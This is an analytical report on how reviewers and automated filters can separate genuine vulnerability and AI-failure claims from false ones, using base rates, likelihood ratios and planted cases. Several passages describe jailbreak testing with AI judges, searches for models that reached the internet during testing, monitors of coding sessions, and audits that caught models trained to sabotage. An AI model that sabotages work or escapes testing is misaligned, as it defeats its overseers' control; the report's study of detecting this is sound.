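The likelihood ratio measures how strongly passing a test supports the conclusion that a claim is genuine. For a pass-or-fail test, it is the share of genuine claims that pass divided by the share of false claims that pass. If 2% of claims are genuine, the odds are 1 to 49. If 80% of genuine claims and 4% of false ones pass a reproduction test, the ratio is 20. Multiplying the odds by 20 gives 20 to 49, so a claim that passes has a 29% chance of being genuine.

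The table follows 1,000 distinct claims through the first three steps, using invented pass rates.

| | Genuine claims left | False claims left | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| After completeness check (keeps 90% of genuine, 60% of false) | 18 | 588 | 3% |
| After duplicate removal (wrongly drops 10% of each) | 16 | 529 | 3% |
| After reproduction (keeps 80% of genuine, 4% of false) | 13 | 21 | 38% |

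Experts have 34 claims left to read, but the three steps have kept only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 65%, of the genuine findings. An expert with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% would accept about ten genuine claims and one false one. If the same expert read all 1,000 claims, they would accept 16 genuine claims and 49 false ones. At half an hour per claim, reading all 1,000 would take 500 hours, compared with 17 hours for the 34.

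A failed test is also evidence, but it seldom proves that a claim is false. With these numbers, a claim that fails reproduction still has about a 0.6% chance of being genuine. That is too low to justify reading most such claims, but may be high enough if the alleged flaw is very serious. A team can therefore move failed claims down the list instead of deleting them.

A red team can multiply the ratios only if each one applies to the claims that passed the earlier steps. A second test that makes the same mistakes as the first adds little information.

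Requiring several scanners to agree can also discard good findings. Contrast ran three AI scanners on 50,000 lines of code. They produced 59 different findings, and all three agreed on only three. The two clearest genuine flaws were each reported by only two scanners, so requiring all three to agree would have discarded both.

### Losses in automatic tests

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest for AI systems that find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. Organisers had planted most of the flaws, so they knew what the systems should find. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), analysing the contest in *SoK*, give examples of automatic tests discarding genuine findings.

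One flaw crashed the program only on the second run. The organisers ran demonstrations 100 times by default, but systems that ran theirs only once threw away valid ones. Another program had five separate memory errors in one function that differed only by line number, so coarse deduplication treated them as the same flaw.

AI failures are even harder to reproduce, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. If a model misbehaves in 2% of attempts, a single repeat will miss the failure 98% of the time. With 100 repeats, the team would have an 87% chance of seeing it at least once.

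Reproduction is also better at confirming claims than at refuting them. The contest asked teams to judge 13 security warnings, of which eight were valid. Systems that relied on a working demonstration could confirm valid warnings but couldn't show that the others were false. Two teams that didn't depend on demonstrations judged ten and nine of the 13 correctly.

Duplicate reports of a real flaw waste time, but they aren't false claims. The security company VulnCheck found more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones in Anthropic's public ledger, and questioned Anthropic's true positive rate partly for that reason. Since Anthropic counts a duplicate as a real flaw, the ledger is weak evidence that the rate is wrong.

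### Why reviewers reject bug reports

*From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of rejected reports. It covers 9,942 reports that companies had disclosed on HackerOne, of which reviewers had accepted 8,542 and rejected 1,400. The researchers classified why reviewers rejected reports of information disclosure, the most common type of flaw.

Some of those reports were spam, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, but many of the categories cover accurate observations that didn't matter for security. A reporter might find a password that was only a placeholder, a version number that was already public, or behaviour that the company intended. Other reports concerned systems outside the bounty's scope or flaws with too little impact to act on.

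The researchers then tested whether language models could predict the reviewers' decisions. GPT-5 correctly classified 91% of the valid reports but only 28% of the invalid ones. Its overall accuracy was 82%, below the 86% it would have achieved by accepting every report. A "valid" verdict from GPT-5 had a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, which would raise a report's chance of being genuine from 2% to 2.5%.

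GPT-5 did much better with examples of past decisions. For information disclosure reports, the researchers gave it up to three similar earlier reports, with the reasons for any rejections. It then recognised 86% of invalid reports and 89% of valid ones, so a "valid" verdict had a likelihood ratio of about 6. That verdict would raise a report's chance of being valid from 2% to 11%. Adding only the company's list of in-scope systems made GPT-5 less accurate, perhaps because the lists were too general.

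A project could try this with its own records, but the results may not carry over to a queue full of AI-written reports. The sample included only reports that companies had disclosed, and 86% of them were valid. The answers counted as correct were the reviewers' own decisions, so a model that matched them perfectly would repeat the reviewers' mistakes. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and newer ones may need less help.

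### What reproduction cannot settle

A demonstration can prove that a program crashes without proving that an attacker could benefit, so a perfect reproduction test would let through every real bug wrongly reported as a vulnerability. In the first six years of curl's bounty, 15 of every 100 reports were vulnerabilities and another 20 were ordinary bugs. A test that kept all 35 and rejected everything else would have had a likelihood ratio of only 4.25, and 57% of the reports that passed would have been ordinary bugs. The ratio would be lower today, since ordinary bugs now make up more of the queue.

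Automatic checks have a similar weakness when they test repairs. Zhang and colleagues gave two AI agents the contest's flaws to fix. When people read the patches that had passed every automatic check, they found that 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's were wrong. Some patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause.

Repeating a conversation may show that a model reliably gives a harmful-looking answer, but not that the instructions in the answer would work or that the model would behave the same way outside a test. Answering those questions takes an expert, and sometimes another experiment.

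### When an AI judge raises the alarm

Automated safety tests often use an AI judge to decide whether a model's answer is harmful. When people check the flagged answers, they agree with the judge from about 20% to more than 90% of the time.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) has by far the largest sample. The researchers attacked four open-weight models with requests for harmful content, and an AI judge flagged 6,642 answers as harmful. Human labellers agreed with the judge on 1,437 of them, or 22%. They counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't have worked, so the share that could have caused real harm was probably lower.

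Some attack methods select for the judge's mistakes. One tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the answer the judge rates as most harmful. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, then 10,000 harmless answers will produce about ten false alarms, and the attack will appear to succeed even though the model did nothing harmful. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request before concluding that an attack works.

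*Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) also found that a judge flagged too many answers as dangerous. It flagged 41% of 194 answers, while people rated 13% dangerous. At most a third of its flags were therefore right, even if it caught every answer that people rated dangerous.

Two other judges look much better. In *SARSteer* (2025), people agreed with 183 of 226 flags (81%). The other 43 flagged answers all began with a clear refusal and continued with harmless material, such as an explanation of why the request was dangerous. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports that people agreed with 94% of flags.

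The gap between 81% and 94% is weak evidence of which judge was better. The SARSteer judge flagged 98% of the unsafe answers and 14% of the safe ones, a likelihood ratio of about 7. The other paper's figures imply that its judge flagged about 87% of unsafe answers and 13% of safe ones, which also gives a ratio of about 7. The second judge's flags were right more often mainly because about 72% of the answers in its sample were unsafe, compared with 37% in the SARSteer sample. If only 2% were unsafe, about one flag in eight would be right with either judge.

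A second AI judge may not help much. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested several other judges on 2,746 of the flagged answers, half of them harmful, and they did little better than chance. One judge had already flagged all of these answers, so the easy cases were gone. The result is therefore better evidence of how little a second judge adds after the first than of the paper's broader claim that AI judges are unreliable in adversarial testing generally.

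Searches of real records face much lower base rates. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for models that had reached the open internet during testing. Anthropic flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts (1.9%) for closer review, still far too many for people to read. If one transcript in a million contained a genuine finding, a test would need a likelihood ratio of about a million for a flag to be as likely right as wrong.

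Anthropic also searched about 133 million conversations from contractors who had used its models with some safety filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026) reports that staff read 62 conversations that an AI model had tagged as high-risk and found none that gave an attacker usable help. This is reassuring about the flagged conversations but doesn't show what the AI model missed.

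OpenAI can partly check what its monitor misses by comparing alerts with employee reports. The monitor raised about 1,000 moderate alerts from tens of millions of coding sessions, and the company's own red-teaming caused many of those alerts. IT Brief UK reports that the monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. But employees probably notice the more obvious failures, so the monitor may do worse on subtle ones.

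Tests on models already known to be harmful or harmless can measure both missed problems and false alarms. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an automated auditor identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But a method that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

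### Penalties for bad submissions

AIxCC also discouraged teams from submitting guesses. The scoring guide from AIxCC (2025) multiplies a team's score on each challenge by

1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r is the share of its submissions that were accurate. At 90% accuracy the penalty is negligible. At 50% a team loses 6% of its score, and at 5% it loses 81%. Demonstrations that caused no reproducible crash counted as inaccurate, as did patches that fixed nothing. Duplicate demonstrations that worked didn't affect accuracy. A team that wrongly linked a demonstration to a patch lost points directly.

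Theori had more points than Trail of Bits before a 16.3-point penalty for inaccuracy, but finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits. Trail of Bits (2025) reported 90% accuracy for its own system.

Even so, the rule is lenient towards unlikely claims. Suppose all submissions are worth the same, and a team has made 10 accurate and 15 inaccurate ones. Another accurate submission would raise its score by 1.08 times the value of one submission, while another inaccurate one would lower it by 0.14 times that value. It is therefore worth submitting any claim with more than about an 11% chance of being right, and the threshold is rarely higher for other mixes of accurate and inaccurate submissions. That may be fine when a computer checks the submissions, but a maintainer who spends an hour on each would want a stricter rule.

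HackerOne's reputation points are stricter in some cases. According to Zheng and colleagues, a reporter gains seven points when a company fixes the flaw, loses five if the report is "not applicable" and loses ten if it is spam. If a fix and "not applicable" are the only possible outcomes, submitting a report raises the reporter's expected reputation only when the chance of a fix is above 42%. But a reporter loses no points for an "informative" report, a category that covers many real bugs that don't matter for security. So the penalty is weakest for the kind of false claim that has become more common at curl.

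Reputation can also affect the review itself. Zheng and colleagues found 259 pairs of very similar reports that received different outcomes. In 60% of the pairs, the reporter with the higher reputation got the better outcome, and in 25% the reporter with the lower reputation did. This could be bias, but a good record is also legitimate evidence that a report is genuine. Accepted reports also raise reputation, so some reporters may have had higher reputations because of the better outcomes.

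### Which claim to read first

Ranking by claimed severity rewards exaggeration. Cantina, which runs security contests, gives ten points for a high-severity finding and three for a medium one. If judges simply downgraded overstated findings, a contestant would lose nothing by calling every medium flaw high. If they gave no points for an overstated finding, calling a medium flaw high would still raise the contestant's expected score whenever the claim had more than a 30% chance of being accepted.

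AI scanners can get severity wrong without any such incentive. Contrast's simple scan gave very different ratings to code that worked the same way. It rated one database query as critical because an attacker might insert commands into it, but the query used only a fixed value that no user could change. In Anthropic's May figures, reviewers kept the high or critical rating for 69% of the real flaws that Mythos had rated that way. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* cites an earlier, more favorable result of 89% agreement on the severity of 198 findings, but notes that this doesn't show how often the model flagged safe code.

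Good writing is also an unreliable sign that a finding is genuine. Stenberg's slides describe AI reports as "Polished, professional, often wrong about security". Suppose that 60% of genuine reports and 10% of false ones used to be well written. Good writing would then have had a likelihood ratio of 6. If AI tools make 90% of both kinds well written, the ratio falls to 1, and sorting by polish no longer helps a team find the genuine reports sooner.

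Ranking claims by the probability that they are genuine avoids these problems but ignores harm. Harm can be measured as the number of hours of lost work that would hurt the project equally.

| Claim | Chance it is genuine | Harm if missed | Chance × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minor leak of user data | 60% | 10 hours | 6 hours |
| A flaw that lets an attacker run code | 5% | 1,000 hours | 50 hours |

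Ranked by probability, the leak comes first. Ranked by probability times harm, the more serious flaw does, even though it is probably false.

Review time matters as well. If the leak takes half an hour to check and the serious flaw takes ten hours, reviewing the leak protects against 12 hours of harm per hour of work, compared with five for the serious flaw, so the leak should go first. But the team could begin with a quick reproduction test of the serious claim. If the claim passed a test with a likelihood ratio of 20, its chance of being genuine would rise from 5% to 51%, and the claim would move well ahead of the leak.

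This ranking works only if the harm estimate isn't exaggerated. A reporter who could set the figure could inflate it to move up the queue. The team can instead base its estimate on facts that are harder to inflate, such as how many people use the affected feature and whether an attacker could reach it over the internet. For an AI failure, the team could consider what tools the model had and what it could have done with them.

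## Can feedback, planted cases or second opinions reduce misses?

All three can reduce misses. Feedback and planted cases do so mostly by making reviewers more willing to accept claims, so reviewers also accept more false ones. Second opinions can add evidence, but a majority vote can increase misses when genuine findings are rare.

### When a majority vote adds misses

Taking a majority verdict from several reviewers can increase misses when genuine findings are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping and colleagues reanalysed the student volunteers' answers from Trueblood's blood-cell study. When 10% of the images showed blast cells, individual students missed 51.1% of the blasts on average. The researchers then drew seven answers at random for each image and took the majority verdict. In most conditions the majority made fewer errors than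 individuals, but at 10% prevalence it missed a larger share of the blasts, and misses rose as the number of voters grew from one to seven.

In the paper's data, false alarms fell as blasts became rarer. This contradicts the claim in its introduction that false alarms rise along with misses when targets are rare.

If three people each have an independent chance p of recognising a blast, the majority recognises it with probability

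p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If each person independently misses a finding with probability p, a majority vote misses it more often than one person would when p is above 50%, and less often when p is below 50%. People who each miss 51.1% of blasts would miss 51.6% when voting in groups of three and 52.4% in groups of seven.

The damage is greater when reviewers are stricter. At a base rate of 5%, a reviewer with a d' of 2 who aims only for accuracy misses 68% of genuine findings. The table shows what happens to 1,000 claims if three such reviewers work independently.

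| Rule for accepting a claim | Genuine findings accepted (of 50) | False claims accepted (of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 16 | 6 |
| At least two of three accept | 12 | fewer than 1 |
| At least one of three accepts | 34 | 19 |

If a single reviewer relaxed their criterion until they also accepted 19 false claims, they would accept only 24 genuine findings. Two more readings provide the evidence needed to accept the other ten, but they triple the reviewing hours.

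Two reviewers' misses are not fully independent. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that in the 2007 baggage experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes more encouraging results from other studies. In one laboratory mammogram task, having two people read each image significantly reduced misses. In another experiment, people missed fewer rare targets when each searched for a different type. A software project could similarly ask one reviewer to look for memory errors and another to look for ways to bypass the login.

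### Changing the feedback

Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app where users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. A third of the images had known answers. Participants saw the correct answer after judging each of these, and their prizes depended on their accuracy on this third. The other two-thirds represented the real work and came without feedback, and 20% of them showed blasts.

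The researchers showed blast cells in 20% of the feedback images for some participants and 50% for others. They also asked some participants for a yes or no and others for the probability that the cell was a blast.

When 20% of the feedback images showed blasts, individuals missed about 35–40% of the blasts in the real work and wrongly flagged about 10–15% of the other cells. When 50% of them showed blasts, misses fell and false alarms rose, so errors were split much more evenly between the two types.

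This is good evidence that a team can change how strict its reviewers are without changing the real queue. The evidence that the feedback itself caused the change is weaker, because the balanced feedback images also raised the share of blasts among all the images people saw from 20% to 30%. That increase could have made people more lenient even without the feedback.

Honest feedback on a queue of mostly false claims could make reviewers even more inclined to reject claims. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments that countered this tendency with false feedback, for example by telling people that some of their correct rejections were misses. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* also reports a benefit. False feedback would work poorly in a software project because maintainers could check the code and discover that the feedback was wrong.

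### Recalibrating a crowd

Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers reduced misses when the researchers averaged the responses. In the group whose feedback images were 20% blasts, the average of nine yes-or-no answers missed 28% of blasts, and the average of nine probabilities missed far fewer. This is because a hesitant answer of 40% still raises the average, while the same person's "no" would count as zero.

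The researchers then adjusted the probabilities with a formula that works on log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. If p is the stated probability and f(p) is the adjusted one,

ln(f(p) / (1 − f(p))) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β.

Changing β moves every answer up or down. An α above 1 pushes answers away from 50%, and an α below 1 pulls them towards it. The researchers chose the values that best fitted the images whose correct answers were known, then applied them to the rest. For example, with an α of 3 and a β of 2.8, an answer of 36% becomes 75%, and an answer of 10% becomes 2%.

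They first fitted the formula to each person separately, then averaged nine of the adjusted answers for each image and fitted the formula again to those averages. These are the error rates for the group whose feedback images were 20% blasts, counting any probability above 50% as a "yes".

| | Blasts missed | Other cells flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, before adjustment | about 35–40% | about 10–15% |
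| Individuals, after adjustment | about 58% | about 3% |
| Crowds of nine, individual adjustment only | about 55% | under 3% |
| Crowds of nine, individual and crowd adjustment | about 9% | about 3% |

Epping and colleagues say that individual adjustment can overcorrect when targets are rare and can be unstable when each person has judged few images with known answers. Someone who judged the minimum of 200 images would have seen about 67 with known answers, including only about 13 blasts.

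But a perfect adjustment would have raised misses too, because when only 20% of cells are blasts, a well-calibrated probability for a doubtful cell is usually below 50%. The individuals' original error rates imply a d' of about 1.5. At that base rate, the most accurate criterion for someone with this d' misses 57% of targets and flags 5% of non-targets, which is close to what the adjustment produced.

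Averaging those honest but cautious answers makes the crowd too cautious. Suppose nine people with independent evidence each put the chance of a blast at 36%, when the base rate is 20%. Each person's evidence more than doubles the odds, and all of it together would make a blast almost certain, but their average is still 36%. In the experiment, about 75% of the images with averages between 29% and 43% were blasts. The second adjustment moved many of these averages above 50%, which cut misses with little increase in false alarms.

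The researchers didn't test the crowd adjustment without the individual one, so we can't tell whether both steps are necessary. They also tested only one task, in which people judged single images.

A vulnerability team could use the method if several people separately gave a probability for each report and the team had enough similar reports with known answers. Nine half-hour reviews would take four and a half hours per report, which few projects could spare. Nine two-minute first impressions would take 18 minutes and might help the team decide which reports to investigate first, if they contain useful evidence.

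Even a single reviewer's adjusted probabilities are useful if the team doesn't require a 50% probability to accept a claim. If a miss is k times as bad as a false acceptance, the team should accept any claim whose probability of being genuine is above 1/(1 + k). When k is 19, the threshold is 5%.

### Bursts of frequent targets

Planted cases can make targets seem more common than they are. In one of the 2007 baggage experiments, volunteers searched 1,000 bags without feedback, and 2% of the bags contained a weapon. The researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 extra bags, half of them with weapons, and gave feedback during the bursts. The share of weapons that volunteers missed was then no larger in the ordinary bags than in the bursts. Volunteers also raised more false alarms, and d', a measure of how well they could tell bags with weapons from bags without, stayed about the same.

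Chen and Howe note that bursts also improved d' in two later studies, one of cytologists and one of newly trained airport screeners. The screeners' better detection carried over into the next block, when threats were rare again, according to *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* (Hopkin). But the effect of a burst seems to wear off within a few dozen trials. The bursts in the 2007 experiment also increased the number of bags by 40%.

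Spreading the planted cases through the queue seems to work as well as showing them in a single burst. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports an experiment in which 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. About half of the students also got 50 extra displays, all containing a T, scattered among the originals. The others got their 50 extra displays in a single burst, and only half of these contained a T. With feedback on the extra displays, both groups found more of the Ts in the original displays than they did without the extra ones. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

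The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. In a second experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os. When every planted target was a T, students found more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that students looked first at items that resembled the target they had seen most often in the planted displays, which may explain the difference. They did not inspect more items in total.

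A fourth experiment tested whether the feedback was necessary. Students found the target that was planted more often 79% of the time with planted displays and 71% of the time without them, and the improvement did not depend significantly on feedback. This supports the idea that the balanced images on DiagnosUs worked partly by making blasts seem more common. Students missed about 30% of the planted targets without feedback, so feedback may still help people learn about targets they would otherwise overlook.

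Planted cases may well raise false acceptances when people review AI claims. When people searched for a letter T, false alarms were rare from the start because a T is easy to recognise once someone looks at it. Chen and Howe used harder targets, fuzzy discs that resembled malignant tumours, among sharp-edged discs that resembled benign ones. Either two people read each image, or one person read it among many planted targets, and each person saw the same number of images either way. Planted targets raised both hits and false alarms, while d', a measure of how well people distinguish targets from non-targets, was about the same.

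That experiment had only 14 first readers, so it could have missed a modest difference in d'. The amount of work may also have differed, even though the number of images was the same. In a similar experiment with letters, people spent 23 seconds on each image they judged empty in the planted-target condition, compared with 14 seconds under double reading. Chen and Howe did not recommend a clinical trial of planted cases.

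### Fictional threats at airports

Many airports already plant cases through *threat image projection*, which adds a recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or other threat to the image of a real passenger's bag. Typically 1–4% of bags get one. If the screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again without it.

In the largest field study, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared these results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through in their baggage. Screeners who spotted more of the fictional threats were more likely to catch the real ones. The average chance of passing a covert test was 79%,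 and a screener who scored one standard deviation above average on the fictional threats would have had a chance of about 85%.

Projection is a reasonable measure of how well screeners detect real threats. But the study had no comparison group without projection, so it can't show whether projection improves detection.

The probe-trial paper cites a comparison in which detection rates rose at airports that had adopted projection, relative to airports that had not. Screeners also said the system made their work more engaging. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because airports that adopt a new system may differ in other ways, such as training. Data on projection performance are classified in the United States, so outsiders would find the question hard to settle. The official data have also been incomplete. In 2016 the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reported that airports had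 not submitted all their projection results to the national database, which limited the use of the results for training.

Fictional threats don't always look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images. About a third of the images contained a visible flaw, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners could learn to look for these signs instead of threats.

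The effect on scores appears to be small. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports a later experiment in which 83 screeners found threats easier to spot when they were badly aligned with the rest of a bag's contents. The paper estimates that without this flaw the airport's miss rate on projected threats would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

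### Planted cases as an audit

A team can also plant cases just to find out how many genuine findings it misses. The 2013 mammography study by Evans and colleagues is a good model because the researchers added cases slowly enough that cancer stayed rare and the radiologists did not recognise the tests.

An audit needs different planted cases from a retraining programme. Frequent planted genuine findings that come with feedback change the behaviour the audit is meant to measure. Epping and colleagues therefore recommend keeping one set for monitoring, with the same prevalence as the real work, and another for feedback, with whatever prevalence reduces the bias.

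Suppose a vulnerability team plants 50 genuine reports over a year and its reviewers reject ten. The estimated miss rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 33%. At half an hour per report, reviewing the planted reports takes 25 hours. Showing that fewer than one in 91 rejected reports is genuine would require rechecking 270 of them, which would take 135 hours.

The same audit would provide little information about any one reviewer. Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 projected threats per screener to tell strong screeners from weak ones with modest reliability, and more than 200 on average to reach the reliability recommended when scores have consequences for individuals. If 3% of reports were planted, a maintainer who reviewed seven a week would see about 11 planted reports a year. A project should therefore use the audit to judge the review process as a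 whole rather than individual reviewers.

### What a planted vulnerability would need

No study above planted genuine AI claims in a reviewer's queue, so the following is an inference from bags, cells and letters.

The genuine examples have to be realistic. An old vulnerability that the project has already fixed won't work if the reviewer checks the current code, where the flaw no longer exists. The team could add a flaw to a private copy of the software, but reviewers might notice that only planted reports refer to that copy. A recent flaw that one reviewer has confirmed and the others haven't heard about would be more convincing. Rewriting each planted report with the AI tools that real reporters use would remove some of the remaining clues.

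Planted cases should also cover many kinds of flaw. If students who saw planted Ts got no better at finding Os, reviewers who see only planted memory errors may get no better at recognising a flaw in how a program checks passwords. For reports of AI misbehaviour, a team could use transcripts from models trained to sabotage their work, mixed with less obvious failures.

The answers used for feedback must be reliable too. The curl team has confirmed a vulnerability and later decided it was just a bug. Such a case in the feedback set would teach reviewers to accept the wrong reports. Several experts should agree on each answer beforehand. Borderline cases are better left out of the feedback, although an audit might include them separately.

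Reviewers can know that some cases are planted, as long as they don't know which ones. Chen and Howe told their participants that they were adding targets and why, and the participants still became more willing to report a target.

The extra review time depends on how common the team wants genuine findings to seem. If 5% of the 1,000 reports in a queue are genuine, the team would have to plant about 188 more genuine reports to raise that share to 20%. Reviewing the planted reports would take 94 hours at half an hour each. If reviewers with a d' of 2 had been aiming for accuracy and adjusted fully to the new rate, they would miss 38% of genuine findings instead of 68%. They would catch about 15 more of the 50 genuine findings originally in the queue, but would also accept about 37 more false claims.

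That is about six hours of extra reviewing for each finding recovered, not counting time lost to false acceptances or spent preparing the cases. The real figure would probably be higher, because people usually adjust only partly. Planting cases could still be worthwhile for severe flaws. Raising the apparent base rate to 50% would take 900 planted reports and nearly double the workload.

### Warnings, rewards and breaks

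Telling reviewers to be careful probably does little. Wolfe wrote in Scientific American that people have surprisingly little voluntary control over how rarity affects their search. The probe-trial paper cites experiments that used eye tracking to show people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at. This didn't make their searches more thorough or reduce the effect of rarity.

Changing the question reviewers answer may reduce misses more than warning them does. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports that the effect was much smaller when people had to pick the item most similar to the target in every display. But in a follow-up by other researchers, the effect returned when people then had to say whether the item they had picked was a target. A reviewer could similarly pick the most promising report in each batch of ten. At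 a base rate of 5%, about 60% of batches would contain no genuine finding, so this would help the reviewer decide what to read first but not what to accept.

*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards reduced the prevalence effect. But if a project paid reviewers only for accepting genuine findings, they would have a reason to accept everything, so the project would also have to deduct pay for false acceptances.

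There is less evidence for rest breaks. Screeners at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied changed position about every 20 minutes, but the study didn't compare schedules. Planted cases might show when a reviewer's performance is dropping and they need a break, as the probe-trial paper suggests. This is more practical for a screener who sees hundreds of bags in a shift than for a maintainer who reads one report a day.

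## Can an AI filter raise the base rate that people see?

Planting genuine cases raises the base rate but gives reviewers more to read. An AI filter that removes false claims before reviewers see them would also raise the base rate, and would save time. In a favourable case, the filter halves the share of genuine findings that a project misses. It helps much less if it makes the same mistakes as the reviewers. People who work with imperfect detection aids also tend to overlook what the aid fails to mark, and to ignore the aid if it is often wrong.

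### The favourable case

If 5% of 1,000 claims are genuine, a filter that passes 90% of genuine claims and 10% of false ones will let through 45 genuine claims and 95 false ones. Reviewers then see 140 claims, 32% of which are genuine.

Without the filter, a reviewer with a d' of 2 who aims only for accuracy misses 34 of the 50 genuine findings, or 68%. With the filter, the higher base rate lowers the best criterion from 2.47 to 1.37, and the reviewer misses 12 of the 45 genuine findings that reach them. The filter removes the other five, so the total missed is 17 of 50, or 34%. The reviewer accepts about eight false claims, compared with six without the filter. At half an hour per claim, the review takes 70 hours instead of 500.

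This gain depends on the reviewer knowing that the queue has improved. A reviewer who kept the old criterion would reject 31 of the 45, and the total miss rate would be 71%, slightly worse than with no filter. People's criteria tend to lag behind changes in prevalence, so a project that installs a filter should tell its reviewers roughly what share of the remaining claims is genuine.

The importance of the five lost findings depends on the project's aims. Only one in 172 of the removed claims is genuine. A reviewer who knew this, read them all and aimed for accuracy would accept about 6% of the genuine ones, so the filter removes almost nothing that this reviewer would have found. If the reviewer instead treated a miss as 19 times as bad as a false acceptance, they would accept two or three of the five.

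### When the filter and the reviewer make the same mistakes

So far we have assumed that a false claim that gets past the filter is no more likely than other false claims to convince the reviewer. That seems optimistic if the filter and the reviewer both judge a report by reading it, since a polished report with plausible code could easily get past both.

Suppose the filter still passes 90% of genuine claims and 10% of false ones, but the false claims it passes are the most convincing, so the reviewer's d' for the remaining claims is 1 instead of 2. The queue is still 32% genuine. A reviewer who knows their d' has fallen and aims for accuracy now misses 27 of the 45 genuine claims in the queue. Including the genuine claims the filter rejected, total misses are 64%, almost as many as with no filter. A reviewer who keeps the criterion that was best in the favourable case still misses 34% in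 total, but accepts about 34 false claims along with 33 genuine ones.

A filter is more useful if it relies on evidence the reviewer would not otherwise have, such as the result of running a demonstration of the claimed flaw. This test removes invented flaws but keeps real bugs that aren't vulnerabilities, so the remaining claims can be harder to judge.

### Cancers that the software leaves unmarked

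Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on medical images for a person to check. Unlike a filter, it keeps every image, but cancer is more common in the images it marks than in those it doesn't.

In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) found that people missed fewer cancers when computer-aided detection software marked them correctly, but missed a large proportion when the software was wrong. They proposed that people rely too much on the marks and stop trusting their own search. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) note that people in earlier studies missed more cancers when the software was wrong than when they searched without it.

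Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested whether the timing of the marks mattered. In each of two experiments, 20 students with no medical training searched sets of 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer. The simulated aid marked 60 of the cancers correctly, marked the wrong place on 20 images with cancer, and marked nothing on the other 20. It also marked 225 of the 900 healthy images. The students missed the largest share of cancers on the images without a mark.

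Cancer was present in 26% of the marked images but only 3% of the unmarked ones, so it was reasonable for students aiming for accuracy to want more evidence before reporting a cancer in an unmarked image. This difference in rates can't explain why they also missed many cancers when the mark was in the wrong place, since an image with a mark anywhere was more likely to contain cancer. The mark probably drew their attention away from the cancer.

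Students missed 21% of cancers when they searched each image and gave an answer before seeing the marks, compared with 29% when the marks appeared with the image, without raising more false alarms. The improvement came from images where the mark was in the wrong place. For correctly marked cancers, the miss rate rose from 6% to 11%, perhaps because students were reluctant to change their first answer. When the marks were optional, students asked for them on only 34% of images and missed 32% of cancers.

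Written verdicts are closer than marks on an image to what an AI filter might attach to a claim. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, replaced the marks with messages beside the image and tested 152 non-experts at 10% prevalence. Some people saw a message only when the software flagged a possible cancer. Others saw a verdict on every image, such as "Cancer Absent". The second group relied more on the software and missed more cancers overall, while false alarms did not differ between the groups. If this applies to vulnerability reports, a project should label only the promising ones.

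Warnings about the software were only partly effective. Kunar and Watson warned some participants that the marks could make them miss cancers and told them not to use the marks. When half the images contained a target, the warning reduced misses on images where the mark was wrong. At 10% prevalence, it reduced false alarms but not misses.

These volunteers usually answered within a couple of seconds, so a maintainer with an hour to read a report may rely less on a label. Still, Kunar and Watson cite a study in which eight radiologists found fewer abnormalities in areas the software hadn't marked. Even if reviewers over-rely on labels, labelling has an advantage over removal because reviewers can still find some genuine claims that the AI mislabelled.

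### Alarms that screeners ignore

People can also rely on an aid too little. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, designers of safety systems usually set alarm thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible. Most alarms are then false, and people respond to them more slowly and less often, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect.

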